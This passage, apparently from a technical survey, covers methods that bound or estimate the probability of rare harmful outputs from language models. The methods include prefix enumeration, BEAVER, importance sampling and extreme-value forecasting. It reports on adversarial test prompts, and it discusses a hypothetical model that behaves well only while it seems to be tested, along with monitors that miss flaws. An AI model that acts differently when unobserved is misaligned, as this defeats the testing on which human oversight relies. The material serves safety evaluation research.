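In one experiment, the models continued the sentence "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model produced text leaning towards male terms with probability 0.0365 and towards female terms with probability 0.0030. Each chain had over 250,000 states. Building them took more than six hours, and checking each one took about seven hours. In a test for copyright violations, the probability that Gemma-7B continued the opening of the novel *Lolita* with text very close to the original was 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

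The probabilities that Gross and colleagues call exact are exact for the reduced chain but only lower bounds for the full model. With α = 0.8, the retained text may account for only 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 of the probability after five tokens, and less where the limit of k tokens takes effect. The discarded two thirds could contain many more gendered terms.

Kapoor and colleagues use the same rule to measure harmful reachability, the total probability of harmful continuations. They keep at most two tokens per step for eight steps, so each tree has at most 256 endings. If two tokens always covered α = 0.99 of the probability at each step, the tree would hold at least 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of the total probability. Two tokens often cover less, and then the 92% is not guaranteed. They treat the discarded probability as unknown and report only the harmful total, which gives no upper limit on the probability of harm.

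A test of whether this total predicts actual behaviour used 30 harmful requests, each worded 18 ways, and sampled 100 full answers to every version. A separate classifier labelled which answers were harmful. The rank correlation between the total and the share of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73 for the four models. The total is therefore a reasonable way to rank prompts by risk, even though eight tokens show little more than whether the model has begun to comply.

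They also argue that harmful reachability reveals differences that sampling misses. Three of the models scored 100% under sampling, because every request eventually drew a harmful answer with at least one of the 18 wordings. Their highest reachability across the wordings still differed, averaging 0.91 for two Qwen models and 0.78 for Mistral's. But the 100% score only records whether any sampled answer was harmful, and the share of harmful answers might also have distinguished the models.

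### A guaranteed interval for a manufacturing planner

Spieker and colleagues include the discarded probability in the result. Their method discards any token with a probability below 0.5% and any prefix with a probability below 10⁻⁴. It also cuts off outputs at 20 tokens and rejects malformed ones. Let M be the full model, D the reduced chain, and φ a property that only finished, well-formed outputs can have. They prove that

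P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(unlikely) + P_D(cut off) + P_D(malformed)

Retained outputs keep their original probability, and in the worst case every discarded output has the property. If no continuation can repair a malformed prefix, the last term can be omitted.

They applied this to a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. Its input describes one of 7,840 possible parts by its shape, holes, surface finish and other features, and its output is a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. The planner's developers trained eight versions on between 1% and 70% of these parts, and every version trained on at least 15% made no mistakes on its test set.

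Those accurate versions still gave some probability to other outputs. In the reduced chain, valid outputs had an average total probability of 90.7% for the version trained on 15% of the parts and 97.4% for the one trained on 70%. The remaining 9.3% and 2.6% were unresolved.

On a sample of 200 parts, lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% to explore more outputs reduced the best planner's unresolved mass only slightly, from 2.5% to 1.9%, where it levelled off. This remainder consists of many different outputs that are each extremely unlikely.

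A correct plan first gives the part its basic shape, then removes material, then finishes the surface. The model versions trained on at least 50% of the parts produced a correctly ordered plan with a probability of at least 0.90 for every part in their test sets. This lower bound is guaranteed because including the discarded outputs could only raise the probability.

The guarantee for misordered plans is much weaker. The reduced chains contained no misordered plans for any version trained on at least 10% of the parts, but Spieker and colleagues point out that the discarded outputs may contain some. Even for the best planner, the average upper bound on the probability of a misordered plan is 0.026. A factory that samples thousands of plans would want a much lower bound.

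This planner is easier to check if it always picks the most likely token. It then produces only one plan per part, so an engineer can run it on all 7,840 parts and check every plan.

### Molecules that are complete but impossible

Spieker and colleagues also tested an 87-million-parameter model that writes molecules as strings of characters. Its vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens, compared with the planner's 53. The oracle was RDKit, a chemistry program that checks, for example, whether each atom has a possible number of bonds. For 200 short prompts, the reduced chains had 13,150 states on average and took about eight minutes each to build.

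For 90 of the prompts, the retained outputs included at least one valid molecule. On these prompts, complete strings had an average probability of 0.248 and valid molecules had 0.084, so about two thirds of the probability of complete strings belonged to chemically impossible molecules.

The method found no valid molecule for the other 110 prompts, but this doesn't show that the model can't produce one. Even on the 90 more successful prompts, complete strings covered only a quarter of the probability. Spieker and colleagues attribute the uncertainty mainly to strings that reached the length limit, but these had an average probability of 0.018. Their explanation can be right only if nearly all of the remaining probability belonged to malformed strings.

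### BEAVER

Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, applies prefix enumeration to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It always extends the most probable unresolved prefix. The user sets a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved prefix has a probability above ε or when it reaches its limit on forward passes. The bounds are valid whenever it stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that runs the model on one prefix at a time can reach a given tolerance ε in fewer forward passes than BEAVER. Adding tokens can never make a prefix more probable, so any method must run the model on every unfinished prefix with a probability above ε. BEAVER runs it on exactly those. At each length, fewer than 1/ε prefixes can be that probable, so for answers of up to 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes.

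The theorem does not determine how narrow the bounds will be. Several hundred unresolved prefixes, each with a probability below 0.001, can together account for 20% of the probability.

The experiments covered three kinds of violation:

- **Privacy:** the model outputs one of 3,294 real email addresses from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Answers have up to 16 tokens.
- **Insecure code:** the model continues a C or C++ program, and a rule-based checker finds a known type of security flaw. Answers have up to 32 tokens.
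- **Toxicity:** the model continues a sentence, and a classifier gives the text a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Answers have up to 32 tokens.

Each task had 300 prompts, which combined an ordinary test request with instructions that pressed the model to misbehave. The violation rates are therefore much higher than in normal use. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if the probability of a violation is above 0.1, and "safe" otherwise. The table shows the average bounds on the probability of a violation, and how BEAVER classified the toxicity prompts:

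| Model | Privacy violation | Toxic text | Toxicity prompts: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.483 to 0.487 | 0.092 to 0.316 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.464 to 0.473 | 0.683 to 0.969 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.487 to 0.530 | 0.606 to 0.996 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 to 0.534 | 0.214 to 0.434 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.477 to 0.490 | 0.763 to 0.978 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

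The privacy bounds are narrow because the answers are short and a few email addresses have most of the probability. BEAVER needed 19 forward passes per prompt on average for this task. The toxicity task took 538 passes and left between 0.21 and 0.39 of the probability unresolved. The insecure code task took 1,139 passes and left about 0.25 unresolved for Qwen3-4B.

BEAVER took about two minutes per toxicity or code prompt when it checked 32 prompts at once. A set of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or on two processors for the Llama model. BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can use it only on models whose weights are public.

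### Does BEAVER find more risky prompts than sampling?

BEAVER labelled 969 of the 1,500 prompt-model pairs in the toxicity test as risky. Wadhwa and colleagues report that this is 7.6 times as many as a sampling-based verifier flagged, and that verifier used more forward passes. The comparison depends heavily on how the sampling-based verifier works.

The sampling method draws complete answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, counting repeated answers only once. It does not estimate the violation rate from the share of sampled answers that are violations. To label a prompt risky, it must find distinct violating answers whose probabilities total more than 0.1.

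Enumerating outputs well enough to bound harm is very difficult if toxic text can take thousands of forms. Suppose each toxic answer has probability 0.0001. The verifier would need to find more than 1,000 different toxic answers, but its budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough for only about 78 answers of 32 tokens. It would leave the prompt undecided even if every answer it drew was toxic.

An ordinary tester would count the violations and use a binomial test. If at least 7 of 30 answers are violations, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is above 0.1. A prompt with a true probability of 0.4 would reach that threshold 98% of the time. If the true probability is 0.7, ten answers are enough, because the threshold for ten answers is four violations and the prompt would reach it 99% of the time.

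Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B account for 822 of BEAVER's 969 risky labels, and all three produced toxic text with an average probability of at least 0.6. A few dozen samples would probably have been enough for most of these prompts. Thirty answers take at most 960 forward passes, which is more than BEAVER's average but well within the sampling verifier's budget.

Sampling could also settle many of the undecided prompts. For example, 29 answers without a violation show with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is at most 0.1.

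BEAVER's labels are certain for the given model and oracle, whereas the binomial test can mislabel a prompt. But the test's chance of error can be very small when violations are common. If the tester requires 12 violations in 30 answers before labelling a prompt risky, the chance of wrongly applying that label is at most about one in 65,000.

The factor of 7.6 therefore compares two ways of reaching certainty, and doesn't show that ordinary sampling would miss these prompts. On insecure code, where the probability is less spread out, BEAVER labelled only 1.2 times as many prompts risky as the other verifier. On privacy, both verifiers gave nearly the same labels, but BEAVER needed only a thirteenth as many forward passes. Enumeration is more efficient there because sampling keeps drawing the same few addresses.

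### What wide bounds can establish

A verifier that leaves a probability mass of 0.2 unresolved can still prove that a model often misbehaves. If toxic answers with a total probability of 0.7 are already known, the unresolved answers can only add to it. But the verifier can't show that a harm is rare, because the unresolved mass limits how low the upper bound can go, as with undecided input regions. Even BEAVER's "safe" label allows a violation in one answer out of ten.

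Wadhwa and colleagues tested how much a lower tolerance helps, using Qwen3-4B:

| Tolerance | Insecure code: unresolved | Forward passes | Toxicity: unresolved | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes five to seven times as many forward passes but removes only 16% to 38% of the unresolved mass. A rough extrapolation of the trend for insecure code suggests that reducing the unresolved mass to 0.001 would take about 200 billion forward passes per prompt, so the method is far from being able to bound rare harms.

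The bounds are much narrower when the model samples at a lower temperature and excludes unlikely tokens, as many services do. With a temperature of 0.7, at most 20 candidate tokens per step and a further cut-off for unlikely ones, the unresolved mass for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.011 on insecure code and 0.036 on toxicity after about 305 forward passes. These bounds apply only to those settings, which anyone who downloads the model can change.

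Even a harmless answer can be hard to certify, because it can be worded in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues found an example of this when they tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The chains are too long to enumerate, so they sampled 50 for each of ten prompts and enumerated only the answers that could follow each chain.

In the toxicity test, 301 of the chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended with a decision to refuse. BEAVER proved the answer safe after only one of them, labelled nine risky, and left 291 undecided. These were undecided mainly because a refusal can continue in many ways that are each below the tolerance.

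The same test on insecure code gave clearer results. In 164 reasoning chains, the model drafted code that passed the security checker, but after 80 of them BEAVER proved that the final answer was risky. In the cases Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped just before the line where the flaw appeared, so the final answer didn't necessarily contradict the draft. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would still miss the flaw.

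### From single prompts to a population

BEAVER's bounds apply to one prompt at a time. To draw a conclusion about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treated the 300 prompts in each task as a random sample from a larger collection of 4,096 to 10,000. They counted how many BEAVER had labelled risky and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of the whole collection that it would label risky.

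With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and at least 27% of the insecure-code prompts are risky for each of the five models. For toxicity, the lower bound ranges from 14% of prompts for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

Both ends of these intervals are calculated with undecided prompts counted as not risky. The lower limits therefore hold for the true share of risky prompts, but the upper limits apply only to the share that BEAVER would label risky. To get an upper limit on the true share, an analyst has to count every undecided prompt as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, that raises the upper limit from 23% to 58%, so between 14% and 58% of the prompts are risky. Testing more prompts would barely narrow this range, because most of its width comes from the 104 undecided prompts.

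The percentages also depend on how the researchers built the collection. They generated its adversarial instructions from a fixed set of templates, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter a risky prompt.

### Proving that a rare harm is possible

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search directly for rare harmful answers and compute only a lower bound. They compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to find a direction associated with harm. The search then favours prefixes that are likely and close to that direction.

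The direction only guides the search, so the bound remains correct even if the direction is misleading.

The test used four requests for dangerous or illegal information, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each setting. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, so its lower bound on their probability was always 0. The guided search gave a positive lower bound in nearly every case. For Microsoft's Phi-4 at temperature 1, the bound was between 2 · 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 · 10⁻¹⁴. The highest bound, for a small Llama model, was 1.3 · 10⁻⁶.

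In three of the four tests, the oracle checked answers against a list of three forbidden terms, so it would flag even a warning that mentioned one. With a reliable oracle, a positive lower bound proves that the model can produce a harmful answer, and developers can use the answer found as an example in further training.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared this method with BEAVER on 50 prompts from two of their tasks, using their own implementation. With a similar budget, this method labelled fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did. On toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, for example, it labelled 20 and BEAVER labelled 47. The comparison favours BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky only if violations are common, while Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for harms that are too rare to find by sampling.

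Even a very small lower bound can't show that a model is safe. For the request with the highest lower bound, 1.3 · 10⁻⁶, sampling gave an upper limit of 0.10 at 95% confidence, so the true probability could be about 77,000 times higher than the lower bound.

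## How well does sampling estimate rare harmful outputs of language models?

Enumeration leaves too much probability unresolved to show that a harm is rare, so estimates of rare harms have to come from sampling. Even very rare harms matter for a widely used model. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a billion queries will produce about 1,000 harmful answers, but a test of 1,000 queries would have only a 0.1% chance of producing one.

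That one-in-a-million chance is an average over both the prompts that arrive and the answers the model samples. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes the model answer harmfully 10% of the time, while every other prompt does so with probability 10⁻⁹. The average is then about 10⁻⁶. Among a billion queries, about 10,000 are risky and cause about 1,000 harmful answers, while all the others together cause about one. A tester who picks 1,000 prompts at random and measures each one's probability of a harmful answer exactly has a 99% chance of missing the risky prompts. In that case, the tester would predict about one harmful answer among the billion queries instead of 1,000.

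Most studies deal with one kind of randomness at a time. Some estimate the chance that a random prompt triggers a behaviour in a model that always picks its top-ranked token. Others fix the prompt and estimate the chance that a sampled answer is harmful.

### Rare triggers among random prompts

Wu and Hilton began this line of work for language models in 2024. They asked how often random text makes a small model choose a particular next token, which stands in for a harmful output. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and drew inputs from eight distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters. Each input had 21 to 34 tokens, most of them drawn independently.

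To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimation method a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With so few runs, plain sampling has less than a 1% chance of finding a token whose probability is 10⁻⁷. The true values are themselves rough near 10⁻⁹, because a token that rare appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

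Two of the four methods use importance sampling. One treats each input position separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. The simpler one measures the gap between the target token's score and the highest score on each of many random inputs, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to calculate how often the target would score highest. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It combines the first part from every input with the second part from every input, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the fraction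 of these that would produce the target token.

For example, suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large on one input in 10,000. If the parts are independent, both are large on one input in 100 million, and a sample of 65,536 will almost certainly contain no example. But each part will be large on about six or seven of the sampled inputs, which is enough for QLD to estimate the probability at roughly 10⁻⁸. This estimate can be badly wrong if the parts are not independent, which can happen even when they are uncorrelated, for instance if the same unusual inputs make both extreme.

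Both importance sampling methods beat QLD. The bell curve method did barely better than using the same well-chosen estimate for every token. The position-by-position method did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

Importance sampling is unbiased in principle, while QLD is unbiased only if its two parts are independent. The evidence for their accuracy comes entirely from comparing them with brute-force sampling. All four methods need access to the model's internals. Importance sampling also needs the exact probability of every input, so it can't be used on real user prompts unless a second model approximates their probabilities.

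### Failures that no search can find

Importance sampling estimates a probability of 0 unless it finds at least one input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. This function turns any text into 256 bits, and there is no practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. But the outputs look random, so one can estimate the probability of a particular output as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding such an input.

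A language model might fail in a similar way, behaving well whenever it seems to be in a test and misbehaving only after some sign that testing is over. Testers might never manage to imitate that sign. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure probability over a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model could receive in use.

Estimates from activations could also help prevent such failures. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, developers can train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. Training the model to lower an estimate from activations could reduce the probability of failures that nobody has found. However, the hash example is only a thought experiment, and in Wu and Hilton's tests the methods that search for inputs worked better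 than those that use activations.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu argue that those tests had a flaw in their scoring. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton's score for the error is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of 0 scores infinity, and the importance sampling methods often returned 0. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. Someone using these methods in practice couldn't make this adjustment, because they wouldn't know the true probabilities.

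Parulekar and Liu's replacement score stays finite when an estimate is 0, and users can set how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The score still requires true values for comparison, and it does not change the estimates.

They also developed a method that applies adaptive splitting to activations instead of text, so it doesn't have to find a text that triggers the behaviour. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's final activations, then moves in stages towards activations that would make the target the top-ranked token.

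On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with underestimates and overestimates penalised about equally, the new method beat both importance sampling methods and QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. The best choice therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. Estimates that err on the high side may be better for a safety audit, while less biased ones may be better for deciding which of many possible failures to investigate first.

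An ideal version of the splitting algorithm gives unbiased estimates under the fitted distribution, but that distribution only approximates the model's real activations. On the hexadecimal inputs, for example, a poor fit in the tail made some estimates far too low. The fitted distribution may also include activations that no text can produce. The method requires access to the model's activations, and its tests covered only single tokens in models with up to four layers.

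### Estimates without any samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's expected output without running any inputs through it. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 paper.) The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs.

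Their method summarizes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, which it calculates from the cumulants at the layer before. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones describe how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Like abstract interpretation, this method follows all inputs through the network at once, but it produces an approximation instead of a guaranteed bound.

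Wu and colleagues prove that the new method can be much faster than sampling. For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, plain sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of ε². The new method needs time proportional to n/ε², as long as ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as the network gets wider. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and averages the error over random weights, so the error for a particular network could be larger.

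The rare-event tests used ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover. Each network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the event was that a neuron's input exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,700 plain samples, the method estimated probabilities near 1.8 · 10⁻⁶ with a typical error of less than 30%. A set of 5,700 plain samples would include such an event only about 1% of the time. The method still outperformed its competitors at probabilities nearly 100 times lower.

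The method is weaker on deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling at this width. Training is a bigger obstacle, because it gives the weights a structure that the method does not take into account. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem, so the method can't yet estimate anything about a real language model. It also needs the weights and a mathematical description of the inputs.

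### Rare answers to one prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without using jailbreaks. For each request, they recorded the answer produced by choosing the top-ranked token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

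| Model | Requests with a harmful top-ranked answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of these models look safe if a tester checks only one answer per request. But the last column depends heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once on each request.

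Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, drawing answers from a less safe variant of the model. An answer's weight is a product over its tokens, so small differences between the two models compound. If the variant makes every token in a 100-token answer 5% more likely, the answer's weight is about 1/130.

Very uneven weights would make the estimate unreliable, so Angell and colleagues blend the variant's token probabilities with the original model's, or switch back to the original model partway through the answer. They choose these settings on a tenth of the requests and use them for the rest.

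The method's estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ with about 500 samples, while 500 brute-force samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. The method also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in response to harmless questions, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviours.

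The estimator is unbiased because the variant can still produce any answer that the original model can. But the evidence that it is accurate near 10⁻⁴ is weak, since the reference values came from only 10,000 samples. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 2.5 · 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 · 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answers, so the comparison doesn't test the method on the rarest harms.

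They then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case rising from 5 · 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. Plain sampling confirmed that the wordings with the highest estimates lead to harmful answers after fewer samples. The 5 · 10⁻¹² estimate is much less certain, because it would also be tiny if the less safe variant rarely produced the kind of harmful answer that the original model is most likely to give.

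The method needs the model's weights, and the tests did not include reasoning models or longer conversations.

### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Reliable reference values for very rare events are hard to obtain. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, get around this by choosing events whose probability they can calculate in another way. Their main event is that a particular token v appears somewhere in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. In each ordinary run, they add up

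Σ p(v | text so far)

over all steps before v has appeared. The average of this sum over many runs equals the probability of the event, and every run contributes to it even if v never appears. For the rarest events, with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the reference values had a standard error of only about 1%.

The methods under test could not use this shortcut for their estimates and recorded only whether the event had happened. Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original, and then apply importance sampling to the copy's outputs. Their method needs a score that rises smoothly as the event becomes more likely, whereas Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the behaviour to build its variant.

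The methods were compared by how many samples each needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. For an event with probability p, plain sampling meets this standard once the event has a 95% chance of appearing in the samples, which takes about 3/p samples. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token continuations by GPT-2, the new method needed about 1,100 samples and plain sampling about 92 million. Including the computation used to train the copy, the new method was more than 800 times as efficient. With 128 samples, 95% of its estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

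Training is worthwhile only for rare events. The table shows results for a harder type of event, in which three given words must appear in order within ten tokens:

| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples from the trained copy | Overall saving, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 · 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |
| 1.0 · 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 times |
| 3.0 · 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
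| 5.8 · 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 1.3 · 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

A saving below 1 means plain sampling was more efficient. When the words could appear in any order, the largest saving was 11 times, because the copy had to learn many more ways the event could happen. The number of samples saved was also generally smaller on Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) than on GPT-2 (about 120 million).

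This estimator is also unbiased if the copy can produce every output that counts as the event. Yang and colleagues stress that the weights in a sample can't prove the copy covers all these outputs well. An important type of output can go unnoticed, like the falling shelf in the robot example.

This risk is greater for real harms than for these test events. A single token's probability is an ideal score to train on, but a harmful plan can take many forms, and a score that misses some of them would make the estimate too low. Yang and colleagues showed on 319 events that importance sampling can be accurate down to 10⁻⁹ when a good score is available. None of these events was a realistic harm, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

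### Estimates through an ordinary interface

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's weights or activations. RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, applies subset simulation to prompts and needs only the model's responses.

Subset simulation requires small random changes to the input, which are hard to define for text. RareTrap starts with 200 normally distributed numbers and converts them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a separate model. A small change to the numbers changes few or none of the tokens. The resulting distribution of prompts is precisely defined but does not resemble what people normally type.

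Eshra and colleagues studied two behaviours that waste computation, responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that consist almost entirely of repetition. They tested ten open models for both behaviours and two commercial models for overlong responses. The estimated probability of an overlong response was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 3.4 · 10⁻⁴ for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The Claude estimate used 3,700 queries, and the same number of plain queries would have produced about one overlong response.

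In four tests on open models, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these tests covered. The method also assumes that a model always gives the same response to a given prompt. This was true of the open models but not of the commercial ones, which sampled their answers.

The choice of prompts is a bigger limitation. Replacing the separate model that defines the prompt distribution changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of an overlong response was 0.545 with one distribution and 0.0093 with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often these behaviours occur in real use.

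### From a small test to deployment

All these methods estimate a probability for the prompts that someone chose to study. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead try to predict what will happen when a model receives many more queries than the test contained. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour, and extrapolate how high it will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

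The extrapolation rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard patterns for extreme values. If so, the score that one query in n exceeds grows in a straight line with ln n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to deployment scale.

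Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the Gumbel assumption it shrinks by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 0.002 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000. Small errors grow as the forecast extends to more queries. If the value for 1,000 queries had been 3.2 · 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 would have been about 0.003.

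The same extrapolation gives the chance of at least one failure in deployment. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each query once, this chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For a million queries with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each, it is 63%. For ten million it is 99.995%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

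The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests also used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, as a proxy for the probability of harm. Jones and colleagues did this because sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much computation. Calculating the proxy takes a single run of the model but requires access to its token probabilities. A harmful answer can be worded in many other ways, so the proxy may be far from the real probability of harm.

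Angell and colleagues' estimates can replace the stand-in. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict how risky the worst of the others would be, and the predictions were close to the results. However, they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so most original requests would have had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

No theorem guarantees a forecast from a test of limited size. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. It also assumes that the pattern among the ten riskiest test queries continues among much rarer ones. This assumption fails for the model in which one prompt in 100,000 is risky and every other prompt has a 10⁻⁹ probability of producing a harmful output. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly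 include no risky ones, and the forecast would be 10⁻⁹ for a deployment of any size.

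## When does a correct guarantee fail to describe the deployed system?

Numerical solvers and sound verifiers, like forecasts from test queries, rely on assumptions that extra computation can't check. The environment model has to match the real world, the oracle has to detect harm, the inputs have to come from the assumed distribution, and the network has to behave in deployment as it did during the analysis.

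### Errors in the environment model

The robot's crash probability of 1/901 assumes that one step in 100 from "near hazard" ends in a crash. Suppose engineers took that figure from a log of 1,000 real visits to the hazard, 10 of which ended in a crash. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true rate is 0.0048 to 0.0183, so the overall crash probability could be from 0.0005 to 0.0020. Even though a solver can compute 1/901 to ten digits, the data are too limited to determine the first digit of the real crash probability. An interval MDP can carry this range through the calculation, and the result then holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

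For rare failures, the main obstacle is collecting enough data. To show from real visits that the safer robot's crash rate near the hazard is at most 10⁻⁸, engineers would need about 300 million visits without a crash.

Such a small number usually comes from multiplying larger ones. If the robot has two brakes and each fails on one visit in 10,000, both fail together with probability 10⁻⁸, provided the failures are independent. But if 1% of brake failures come from ice that disables both brakes, the probability is about 10⁻⁶, or 100 times higher. The engineers can measure how often each brake fails, but the probability that both fail depends mostly on how often a shared cause disables them.

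One response is to analyse a range of models, as Gros and colleagues did when they made actions on Racetrack fail more often. Another is to choose pessimistic assumptions. Katz and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft never tries to avoid a collision. This seems pessimistic but may be too optimistic for some encounters, because two aircraft that both manoeuvre can turn into each other's path.

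Neither reply helps with a danger that every model leaves out, such as a shelf that can fall on the robot, but field data can reveal it. If the model predicts 2.2 crashes in 2,000 trips and the robot crashes 10 times, the model is almost certainly wrong, because such a result would have a probability of only about one in 9,000 under the model. The check is much weaker for very rare failures, since both a good and a bad model would predict no crashes in 2,000 trips.

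### Errors in the oracle

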